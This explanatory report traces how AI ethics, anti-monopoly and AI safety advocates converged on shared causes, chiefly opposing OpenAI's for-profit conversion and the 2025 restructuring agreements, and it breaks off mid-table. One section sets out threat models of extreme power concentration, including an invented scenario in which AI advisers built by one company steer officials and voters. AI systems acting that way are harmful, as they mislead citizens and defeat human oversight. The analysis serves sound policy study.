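# Shared policy causes of AI ethics, anti-monopoly and AI safety advocates

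## Who are these three groups, and what kinds of power worry them?

Since about 2023, people with quite different worries about artificial intelligence (AI) have asked governments, mostly in the United States, for some of the same policies. AI ethics advocates focus on the harm AI does now, through discrimination, surveillance or the abuse of workers, and on who controls the technology. Anti-monopoly advocates want to break up or restrain dominant companies, to protect democracy as well as to keep prices down. AI safety advocates focus on catastrophes in which humans lose control of advanced AI or somebody uses it to kill on a mass scale.

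Four causes have drawn support from all three groups. The first is opposition to OpenAI's for-profit conversion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and wanted to free its business from nonprofit control. The second is whistleblower protections, which forbid AI companies to punish employees who report dangers. The third is transparency mandates, which are laws that require AI developers to publish or report specified information about their models, safeguards or incidents. The fourth is public compute, which is computing power for AI that a public body owns or funds and offers to researchers, small firms or public agencies.

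The labels are rough, and several organisations fit more than one. McQue's guide for the US broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

### The organisations

The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Data & Society are AI ethics organisations. AI Now, in New York, studies the AI industry and its hold over the economy and public services. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in 2021, after leaving Google in a dispute over her research. Data & Society, also in New York, does much of its work on labour. In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, its researchers Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) argue that the AI industry relies on weakening workers.

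The anti-monopoly groups include the Open Markets Institute, a nonprofit based in Washington and Brussels. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Open Markets Institute (2025) proposed a fairer market "for the benefit of the public interest rather than corporate profit". Another anti-monopoly group, the Economic Security Project, campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Its California affiliate, Economic Security California Action, works on state bills.

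The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is among the most visible AI safety organisations. It has more than 35 full-time staff, and *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on a single advertising campaign about AI. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy, and ControlAI lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

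AI ethics and AI safety also have different intellectual roots, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes. AI safety grew out of philosophical arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines that escape human control, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, shaped its priorities. AI ethics draws on critical theory and the social study of science. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see an old inequity that the system has reproduced on a larger scale. An engineer might fix a bad objective, but an old inequity calls for changes in institutions, so the two fields were asking for different things well before they began to argue in public.

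### The quarrel of 2023

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write that the two fields had been in tension for several years before media attention, social media posts and open letters made it much more visible. The best known of these letters is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 22 March and which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and objected to leaving decisions about such risks to "unelected tech leaders". The request was narrower than many people assumed, since FLI did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*,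 2023).

FLI cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses serious risks. In it, Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, then a leader of Google's ethical AI research, had criticised large language models for their environmental impact and built-in biases. The four did not welcome the citation. On 31 March they replied through DAIR with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that the harms are "real and present" and come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

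The full reply was angrier. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, the four tied FLI to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in moral decisions today. They argued that talk of an AI utopia or apocalypse exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility onto machines, even though accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Mitchell put the complaint more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk's involvement made matters worse. He had co-founded OpenAI and signed the letter, and his foundation was a major donor to FLI.

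Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. On this view, money, talent and attention are finite, so whatever is devoted to speculative disasters can't help the people AI is already hurting, who are disproportionately marginalized. This holds only if the total is more or less fixed. If worrying about AI-designed weapons makes a legislator more willing to regulate hiring software too, then attention to one danger increases attention to the other.

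AI safety advocates had their own complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. It holds that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but an engineer cannot easily turn them into a change in how a model works. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes ruder dismissals as examples of unproductive confrontation, such as calling ethics researchers "AI capability deniers" or saying they are busy with non-technical problems that have no bearing on humanity's long-term future.

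In May 2023, Free Press, a media-reform group, published a civil-society letter complaining that former technology executives were turning into "fly-by-night activists" after profiting from the systems they had created. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023), which people could cite if they already suspected that such warnings served the companies issuing them.

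The two sides still agreed on a fair amount. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors said they agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also listed "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people" among the pressing dangers, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals", which is close to FLI's objection to unelected tech leaders.

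AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignored each other and were rarely openly hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to score 3,555 papers from the two fields on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined their concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, 32 papers as radical confrontation, and 59 as attempts to bridge the fields. The 95.4% needs some care, since a paper on error rates in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Both studies cover academics, and campaigners have reasons to find allies that academics lack.

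Some campaigners worked across these groups. Encode, a youth-led organisation that began with algorithmic bias, published a joint letter with FLI in October 2023 on "both present harms and emerging threats", seven months after the pause letter. Two anti-monopoly groups also took up safety demands: Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies. The Center for Humane Technology moved from criticising addictive social media to addressing both present and emerging AI risks. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored an AI safety law.

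Encode, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project, the Center for Humane Technology and the Economic Security Project all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with FLI and ControlAI. Its principles include "No AI Monopolies" and a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. AI Now, DAIR and the Open Markets Institute did not sign, although AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker signed as an individual. The three organisations' absence does not show that they refused, but it suggests that the views of groups in the middle are not a reliable indication of what the core of each camp thinks.

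### What each group means by concentrated power

Anti-monopoly advocates worry about control of markets and of the infrastructure that everyone else needs. The Economic Security Project gives the example of cloud computing, the renting of computing power in remote data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply for advanced AI, so a start-up that wants to compete with them may have to rent its machines from them. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) proposes separating the cloud business from the largest platforms and regulating it as a public utility, banning powerful platforms from discriminating among the people and businesses that depend on them, and reversing the investments and partnerships through which big companies have bought influence over AI developers. A letter from Tech Oversight (2023) raised similar ideas, including public options.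 Prices are a small part of the concern, and Open Markets asked regulators to put threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions first.

AI ethics advocates accept most of that analysis, and the AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain* records that AI Now and Open Markets hosted an event together in November 2023. AI ethics advocates also worry about control over workers and the public. The institute's *Artificial Power*, published in 2025, focuses on the relationship between those who deploy a system and those subject to it, such as the job applicant whom software rejects, the employee whose shifts an algorithm sets, and the immigrant whom an agency flags for enforcement. These people often do not know that a system has judged them, and they have little means of contesting the result. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* describes power as unequal control over information, gatekeeping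 of infrastructure and the "hollowing out" of people's agency. A system can give its owner power over people even if it makes bad decisions, because they still have to live with those decisions.

AI safety advocates worry about unchecked control of decisive AI capabilities. Many of them worry first about the AI itself holding that power, but a smaller group, with overlapping arguments, worries about the humans in charge of it. The fullest introduction to the smaller group's case is *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on global problems. Large undertakings have always needed many people, who can refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI systems can do most of that work, a small group no longer has to persuade a large one. If AI also speeds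 up AI research, the leading developer may pull so far ahead that nobody else can compete. Hadshar describes three routes from there to political control, which could reinforce one another: seizing an institution outright (for instance, by commanding a military's AI systems), growing rich enough to bypass institutions, and damaging other people's ability to understand what is going on.

Much of this depends on what AI will become, and AI Now disagrees on that point. Its researchers describe "artificial general intelligence", the industry's term for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, as a mythology that makes one future look inevitable and helps the companies selling it. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was still distinguishing real safety concerns from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". The German organisation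 AlgorithmWatch does take long-term risks seriously, but it objects when discussion of superintelligence displaces the regulation of systems already in use.

### When concentration becomes extreme

Extreme concentration of power means that a very small group can decide matters for a whole society and nobody can check or remove it. Ordinary market dominance falls well short of that. Hadshar points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Dominant companies also still lose in court, as Google did when the US Justice Department proved that it held an illegal monopoly in search.

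Hadshar offers an invented case for comparison. By 2032, an AI company called Apex supplies the software, security and advice for the government council that oversees American AI. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict collapse if the president goes ahead. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of them built by Apex or Paradox, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal to block the merger then fails.

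A 60% share is not unusual, and Google's share of web searches is larger. In the story, the president, the council and the voters all get their information from the company they would have to restrain, and that is the problem. A government could also escape restraint without a market monopoly, for example if military AI systems obeyed one leader and ignored the law. Antitrust enforcement would be of little use against that. Hadshar's possible remedies include mandatory transparency and stronger whistleblower protection, which AI ethics and anti-monopoly advocates already wanted for other reasons.

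### Shared cause, coalition and parallel support

Groups share a cause when they make the same demand, whatever their reasons. They form a coalition when they organise together, by drafting a text, signing a joint letter or dividing up the lobbying. Parallel support is looser, with each group endorsing the same bill on its own, perhaps because of different clauses.

A coalition wrote the Pro-Human declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, and FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate the work, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill* describes a more modest joint effort, a letter in which more than 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Knowledge and the National Whistleblower Center, asked Congress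 to prioritise a single bill. Groups can work together in this way without agreeing on much else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe what they call compartmentalised coexistence, in which one side works on fairness, the other works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and nobody discusses how the two fit together.

Parallel support is the hardest of these to recognise from a list of endorsements. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, combined safety disclosures, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. An organisation that cared only about catastrophic accidents and one that cared only about the dominance of three cloud companies could both have endorsed it without sharing any demands. In the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), Teri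 Olle, who directs the organisation's work in California, welcomed both the new guardrails on AI developers and the investment in public computing power, so in her organisation's case, at least, the cause was shared.

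## Why did all three groups oppose OpenAI's for-profit conversion?

The dispute was about OpenAI's unusual corporate structure, which its founders had designed to keep profit from deciding how the company develops AI. They set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015 because they did not want a commercial company to be the first to build the most powerful AI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes an email from that year in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

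### How OpenAI worked before the conversion

Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, but it came to need far more for computing power, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control through OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned company that managed the subsidiary. The subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission before any obligation to make a profit. Public Citizen (2024) pointed out in its first letter on the subject that OpenAI had warned investors to treat their money as if it were a donation.

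OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said this cap was so high that it might never apply. It cited reports that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, would get 75% of profits until it recovered that sum and then 49%, up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit got 2%. If those reports were right, OpenAI would have had to make roughly $180 billion in profit before Microsoft reached its cap. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but that is also the outcome feared by people who worry about extreme concentration of power.

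AGI was to stay with the nonprofit, which could decide what to do with it, such as offering subsidised access or handing control to a government. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. Six months later the nonprofit's board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and all of OpenAI's staff, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Campaigners later treated this as proof that investors were really in charge. OpenAI described it as a wave of support from a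 dedicated staff, and said that adding five independent directors had made the nonprofit stronger. A former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman offered a financial explanation to the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), saying that employees were about to sell shares and some had millions of dollars at stake.

### What the December 2024 plan would have removed

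On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it wanted to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI needed money, and the $6.6 billion it raised from investors in October 2024 would turn into debt if the company did not become a for-profit business within two years.

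The public has very little control over a PBC. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025) noted that there were no reported cases of such a suit, more than a decade after Delaware passed its PBC law.

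The table gives Not For Private Gain's assessment of six safeguards under OpenAI's old structure, its December 2024 plan and its revised May 2025 plan. "By default" means that ordinary Delaware law applies unless OpenAI wrote stricter terms into the PBC's founding documents.

| Safeguard | Old structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Yes | No | No by default |
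| Leaders owe the mission a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI promises to stop and assist a safer rival | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why two attorneys general could object

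An ordinary company can usually reorganise itself if its owners agree. A charity has less freedom, because the law treats its assets as held in trust for its declared purpose. California's Supreme Court has held that this applies even if donors did not make it a condition of their gifts. OpenAI's founding certificate also "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its purposes.

Switching to another good cause does not satisfy this rule. The San Francisco Foundation's petitioners cited a 1977 case in which a California court refused to let a corporation that had run a hospital spend its assets on medical clinics. The judges said the new use had to fit the organisation's purposes, however desirable it was. By that standard, it is hard to see how a charity for safe AGI could give up AGI in exchange for a budget for schools and health care.

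A charity that exists for all of humanity has no obvious beneficiary to take it to court, so state attorneys general enforce the trust on the public's behalf. Two had authority over OpenAI: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters and built up its assets. Bonta could demand documents, question people under oath and go to court. Both offices would have lost most of their say over OpenAI's AI work once that work moved to a PBC that the nonprofit did not control, so anyone who wanted them to act had to persuade them before the conversion.

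Bonta's office sent OpenAI questions in December 2024, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The same month, Meta urged Bonta to block the conversion, arguing that otherwise start-ups could enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they began to make money. The Markup (2025) covered both Meta's letter and the complaints from nonprofits. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the conversion, but he owned a competing AI company. Bonta's office declined to join him because it did not see how his lawsuit served California's public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* for Reuters. A state bill, AB 501, would have blocked the conversion outright, but its sponsor amended it into a bill about aircraft liens. Her office told KQED that the original subject was complex and needed more time.

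### Public Citizen asked for the money

The consumer and anti-monopoly group Public Citizen complained first. Its president, Robert Weissman, wrote to Bonta on 9 January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI published its plan. He argued that after Altman's return the business appeared to control the nonprofit, when the law required the reverse. Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate and, if this was true, to dissolve the nonprofit and use the value of its assets to endow one or more foundations for "artificial intelligence ethics and safety". The money would have supported both AI ethics and AI safety, whose advocates had spent much of 2023 quarrelling with each other.

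The precedent Weissman had in mind was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. The state intervened, and more than $3.2 billion went to charitable foundations that make grants for health care. One of them, the California Endowment, later signed the San Francisco Foundation's petition about OpenAI.

OpenAI was harder to value. The nonprofit had reported assets of about $18.5 million, while a planned sale of employees' shares valued the business it controlled at $86 billion. Public Citizen argued that a fair price must include a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company. The premium should be unusually large here because new owners could drop the rule that put the mission before profit, which would make the business worth more to investors. The nonprofit also had a claim on all profits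 above the caps, and Weissman did not think the $86 billion fully reflected that.

Three more letters followed. The second, Weissman's *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, repeated the request to dissolve the nonprofit and pass on its assets. The third added safety evidence: OpenAI's safety leaders had left, and the company had replaced their team with a group under Altman (Public Citizen's *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*). OpenAI seemed ready to convert voluntarily by the time of Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, which argued that the charity would then have to give up everything it owned.

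When OpenAI confirmed that it would separate the business from the nonprofit board, Public Citizen's Weissman put the control premium at $30 billion or more. In *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets' Value to Independent Charity*, he called the board "beyond redemption" and insisted that the payment go to a different charity. He also wanted a for-profit OpenAI to share any AGI technology broadly rather than monopolize it. Public Citizen could therefore have accepted a conversion if OpenAI paid enough and the money went to another charity.

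### Not For Private Gain asked for control

Not For Private Gain, a letter to both attorneys general dated 17 April 2025, said in one heading that "No sale price can compensate for loss of control". Its lead authors included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and staff of Encode, the youth-led group that had tried to bridge AI ethics and AI safety in 2023.

Not For Private Gain argued that a charity with billions of dollars could fund research or lobby for regulation, but could not buy as much influence over AGI as OpenAI's nonprofit already had. The signatories compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The comparison also shows a limit of the health insurance precedent. A foundation with Blue Cross's money can pay for health care, which is roughly what Blue Cross was for. But if OpenAI's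 purpose is to steer a technology that only a few companies can build, an endowment is a poor substitute for running one of them.

They also doubted that the nonprofit would receive anything for giving up control. OpenAI proposed to exchange the nonprofit's existing economic interest in the business for shares in the PBC, but had put no separate value on the right to run the company.

OpenAI's main reason for converting was that it needed to compete. The signatories replied that OpenAI's charter did not require it to win. They said that if it mattered that an American company reach AGI before a Chinese one, OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another American company. They saw little in its recent conduct to suggest that humanity would be better off if OpenAI got there first. It had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on AGI safety, and it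 had rushed safety tests to meet a release date. Its best claim to be different from its rivals was its legal duty to the public, which the plan would have removed.

Ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter. One of them, Nisan Stiennon, gave the safety motive in a statement that NBC DFW reported: "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed." Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, also signed, as did Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" and had objected strongly to the pause letter. Other signatories included the Tech Oversight Project, the Center for Humane Technology, a Catholic social justice lobby and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Somebody who thought talk of AGI was hype could still object to investors taking over a charity. But AI Now, DAIR and the Open Markets Institute signed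 neither this letter nor the San Francisco Foundation's petition, so the support from AI ethics and anti-monopoly advocates came from individuals and more moderate groups.

Public Citizen and Not For Private Gain drew opposite conclusions from Altman's firing. Weissman concluded that the board could not be trusted and that regulators should move the value it controlled to an independent charity. Not For Private Gain called for a stronger board, with a majority of directors who had no stake in the business, its own staff and budget, and the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision. An independent charity could publish a damning report on a dangerous model but could not stop its release, while a board with the power to stop it might fail again under pressure from investors and staff.

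### Where the California coalition stood

The largest group of opponents, by number of organisations, came from outside AI policy. On 29 January 2025 the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation, and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works on Latino wealth, led a coalition that asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets (San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025)). According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), more than 50 organisations signed a formal petition on 9 April that would oblige Bonta to respond. The signatories included Teamsters and domestic workers' unions, the racial justice group Color of Change, Oakland Privacy, the Economic Security Project and Tech Oversight California. By August the coalition was calling itself EyesOnOpenAI.

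Much of the petition resembled Not For Private Gain. The San Francisco Foundation and its partners complained that the nonprofit would lose all control of OpenAI's work, and that a PBC's directors would have no duty to the public. They also raised concerns from all three groups: job losses, deepfakes, biased algorithms and surveillance, Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and the closure of the team working on long-term safety.

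They wanted a remedy closer to Public Citizen's. They asked Bonta to sue, to halt the restructuring until he had a full account of the assets, and to have those assets distributed to charities with no ties to OpenAI. They said the valuation had to include the nonprofit's right to direct the business and be at least $97.4 billion, the amount a Musk-led investor group had recently offered.

The petition does not make entirely clear whether the new charities would receive control of OpenAI itself or only its monetary value. In its press release, the coalition asked more plainly that OpenAI transfer "the assessed value" (San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, told KQED that "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." He told Politico that the campaign's only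 aim was for whatever OpenAI had built up for the public's benefit to keep serving the public (reprinted in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*). The coalition agreed with Not For Private Gain about the problem, but it would have accepted terms similar to Public Citizen's.

Blackwell also spoke of "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets", which is too high. Investors valued the whole of OpenAI at roughly that amount, including the parts that belonged to Microsoft, other investors and employees.

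### OpenAI's retreat and its defence

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan to end nonprofit control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. By his account, the campaigners influenced the decision, although he had reason to describe a concession to regulators as a response to the community. Unlike the campaigners, the attorneys general could block the deal, so the campaigners' letters probably mattered most for what they led Bonta and Jennings to ask.

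The subsidiary would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and hold a large block of its shares. OpenAI would also remove the profit caps, which it said had made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate but made less sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is an argument about concentrated power, and it depends on the market staying competitive.

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the California coalition in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They denied that any "conversion" was taking place, since the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit and only its subsidiary would change form. They said the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission. They cited Mozilla,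 the maker of the Firefox browser, as another charity that controls a business.

OpenAI's lawyers denied that it had diverted charitable assets. They said that when the nonprofit transferred assets to the subsidiary in 2019, it received a stake of equal value, according to an independent valuation. That stake, they said, was now the nonprofit's main asset and still served the mission. They argued that the health insurance cases were irrelevant because those insurers had actually converted and because California had relied on a statute that covers only health facilities. The statute is indeed narrow, but the petitioners had also relied on the attorney general's broader power over charities, which does not depend on it.

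OpenAI's lawyers had a stronger case for raising money. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Google planned to spend $75 billion in 2025 and Meta as much as $65 billion. The lawyers wrote that many investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that if it fell behind, AGI might end up with "a few powerful individuals and entities" that had no charitable mission. Lovely contrasted the claim about investors with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of the October 2024 round than was on offer. Both could be true, since a round can fill up even if many investors stay away. OpenAI was in effect using its critics' fear of concentrated power as a reason to let it raise more money, an argument that works only if its mission still binds it after the conversion.

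OpenAI also accused the coalition of wrongly saying that the nonprofit would lose all control, but the statement was accurate when the petitioners made it on 9 April. OpenAI's lawyers added that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors", and mentioned Musk repeatedly. The coalition's co-chair, Orson Aguilar, took this as a claim that its members were working with Musk. Not For Private Gain told Lovely that it had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors and was independent of the other groups raising concerns. So in May 2025 this was still parallel support, with separate groups pressing the same officials with different requests.

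The campaigners at Not For Private Gain welcomed the retreat but thought the nonprofit would still have less control than before. It had managed the business under the old structure, but would now be a powerful shareholder that could choose directors but not run the company from day to day. These directors would still have a legal duty to balance profit against the mission. If the nonprofit fired them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The campaigners wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to say that the mission came first, as the old operating agreement had, and wanted either the nonprofit or an independent body to have the power to enforce it.

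SoftBank, the Japanese investment company leading a $40 billion funding round in OpenAI, did not seem troubled by the retreat. Its finance chief said that for SoftBank "nothing has really changed", although OpenAI still had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to get the full sum (Fortune).

### From separate letters to a joint one

The campaigners began to organise together in the summer of 2025. In June the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, and the Tech Oversight Project published the OpenAI Files, an online archive of evidence about OpenAI's restructuring, leadership and safety practices. On 4 August the Midas Project, EyesOnOpenAI and Not For Private Gain released a joint open letter. Its more than 100 signatories included Hinton, Hart, the actor Stephen Fry, nine former OpenAI employees and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman.

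The organisers made joint opposition possible by putting seven questions to OpenAI, which let them leave aside what should happen to the nonprofit. They asked, among other things, whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, whether profit caps would survive, and whether nonprofit directors stood to gain financially. People who wanted the assets paid out and people who wanted the nonprofit to keep AGI both needed those answers. Their different concerns still showed in the press release, Encode (2025), in which Encode's Nathan Calvin said that OpenAI was "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future", while Aguilar spoke of "billions in charitable assets".

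Bonta and Jennings were meanwhile negotiating with OpenAI. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20, including a rule that the PBC's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security.

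## What did the OpenAI restructuring agreements secure, and have they worked?

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group. Its nonprofit, renamed OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company's shares and can appoint the company's directors. The restructuring agreements are the two documents that set the conditions: the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) of the California Attorney General's Office and a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general. They contain nearly the same conditions.

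Bonta said the concessions would keep the charity's assets in use for their intended purpose and make safety a priority. He also said OpenAI had promised to stay in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Not For Private Gain thought the result was much better than the December 2024 plan but weaker than what OpenAI had before.

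### What OpenAI promised

On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. On everything else they balance profit against the mission, and The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains that a PBC's board decides for itself how to do that. A director voting on whether to release a dangerous model must therefore ignore revenue lost to a delay, but can probably consider revenue when voting on prices or lobbying. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the stricter rule covers, for example, its Pentagon contract.

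The mission is loose enough that a director who believes humanity benefits from getting powerful models quickly could vote for a fast release in good faith. Its current wording does not mention safety, according to a comparison of the mission statements in OpenAI's filings over the years (Fortune, 2026). The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argued there that this omission will make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety.

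OpenAI's 2018 charter fills part of the gap. The agreements require the PBC to publish the charter as the principles by which it carries out the mission, and these include long-term safety. The charter also contains OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it instead. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter one of the key concessions. But OpenAI did not write the promise into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain thinks the promise does not legally bind the company unless it is written there.

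The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is largely responsible for applying the safety rule. It can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. It also has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. Its chair cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all PBC board meetings. The extent of these powers depends on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, neither of which OpenAI has published.

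The Foundation controls the PBC's board through a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC cannot change its mission, be sold or issue new stock that carries a vote on directors without the Foundation's approval. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for the removal.

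The agreements also require OpenAI to keep Bonta and Jennings regularly informed. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The PBC must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a cut in its own rights, and it must pay for any experts the state hires to review the proposal. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorneys general a veto, so one who objected would probably have to go to court.

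Not For Private Gain pointed out that the states might end up watching OpenAI more closely than before. They used to have broad authority over a charity that ran the whole business, but they had to decide to use it. Their authority is now narrower, but it comes with scheduled meetings and specific promises that are easier to enforce than a general duty to the public.

The table follows the same group's comparison.

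| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
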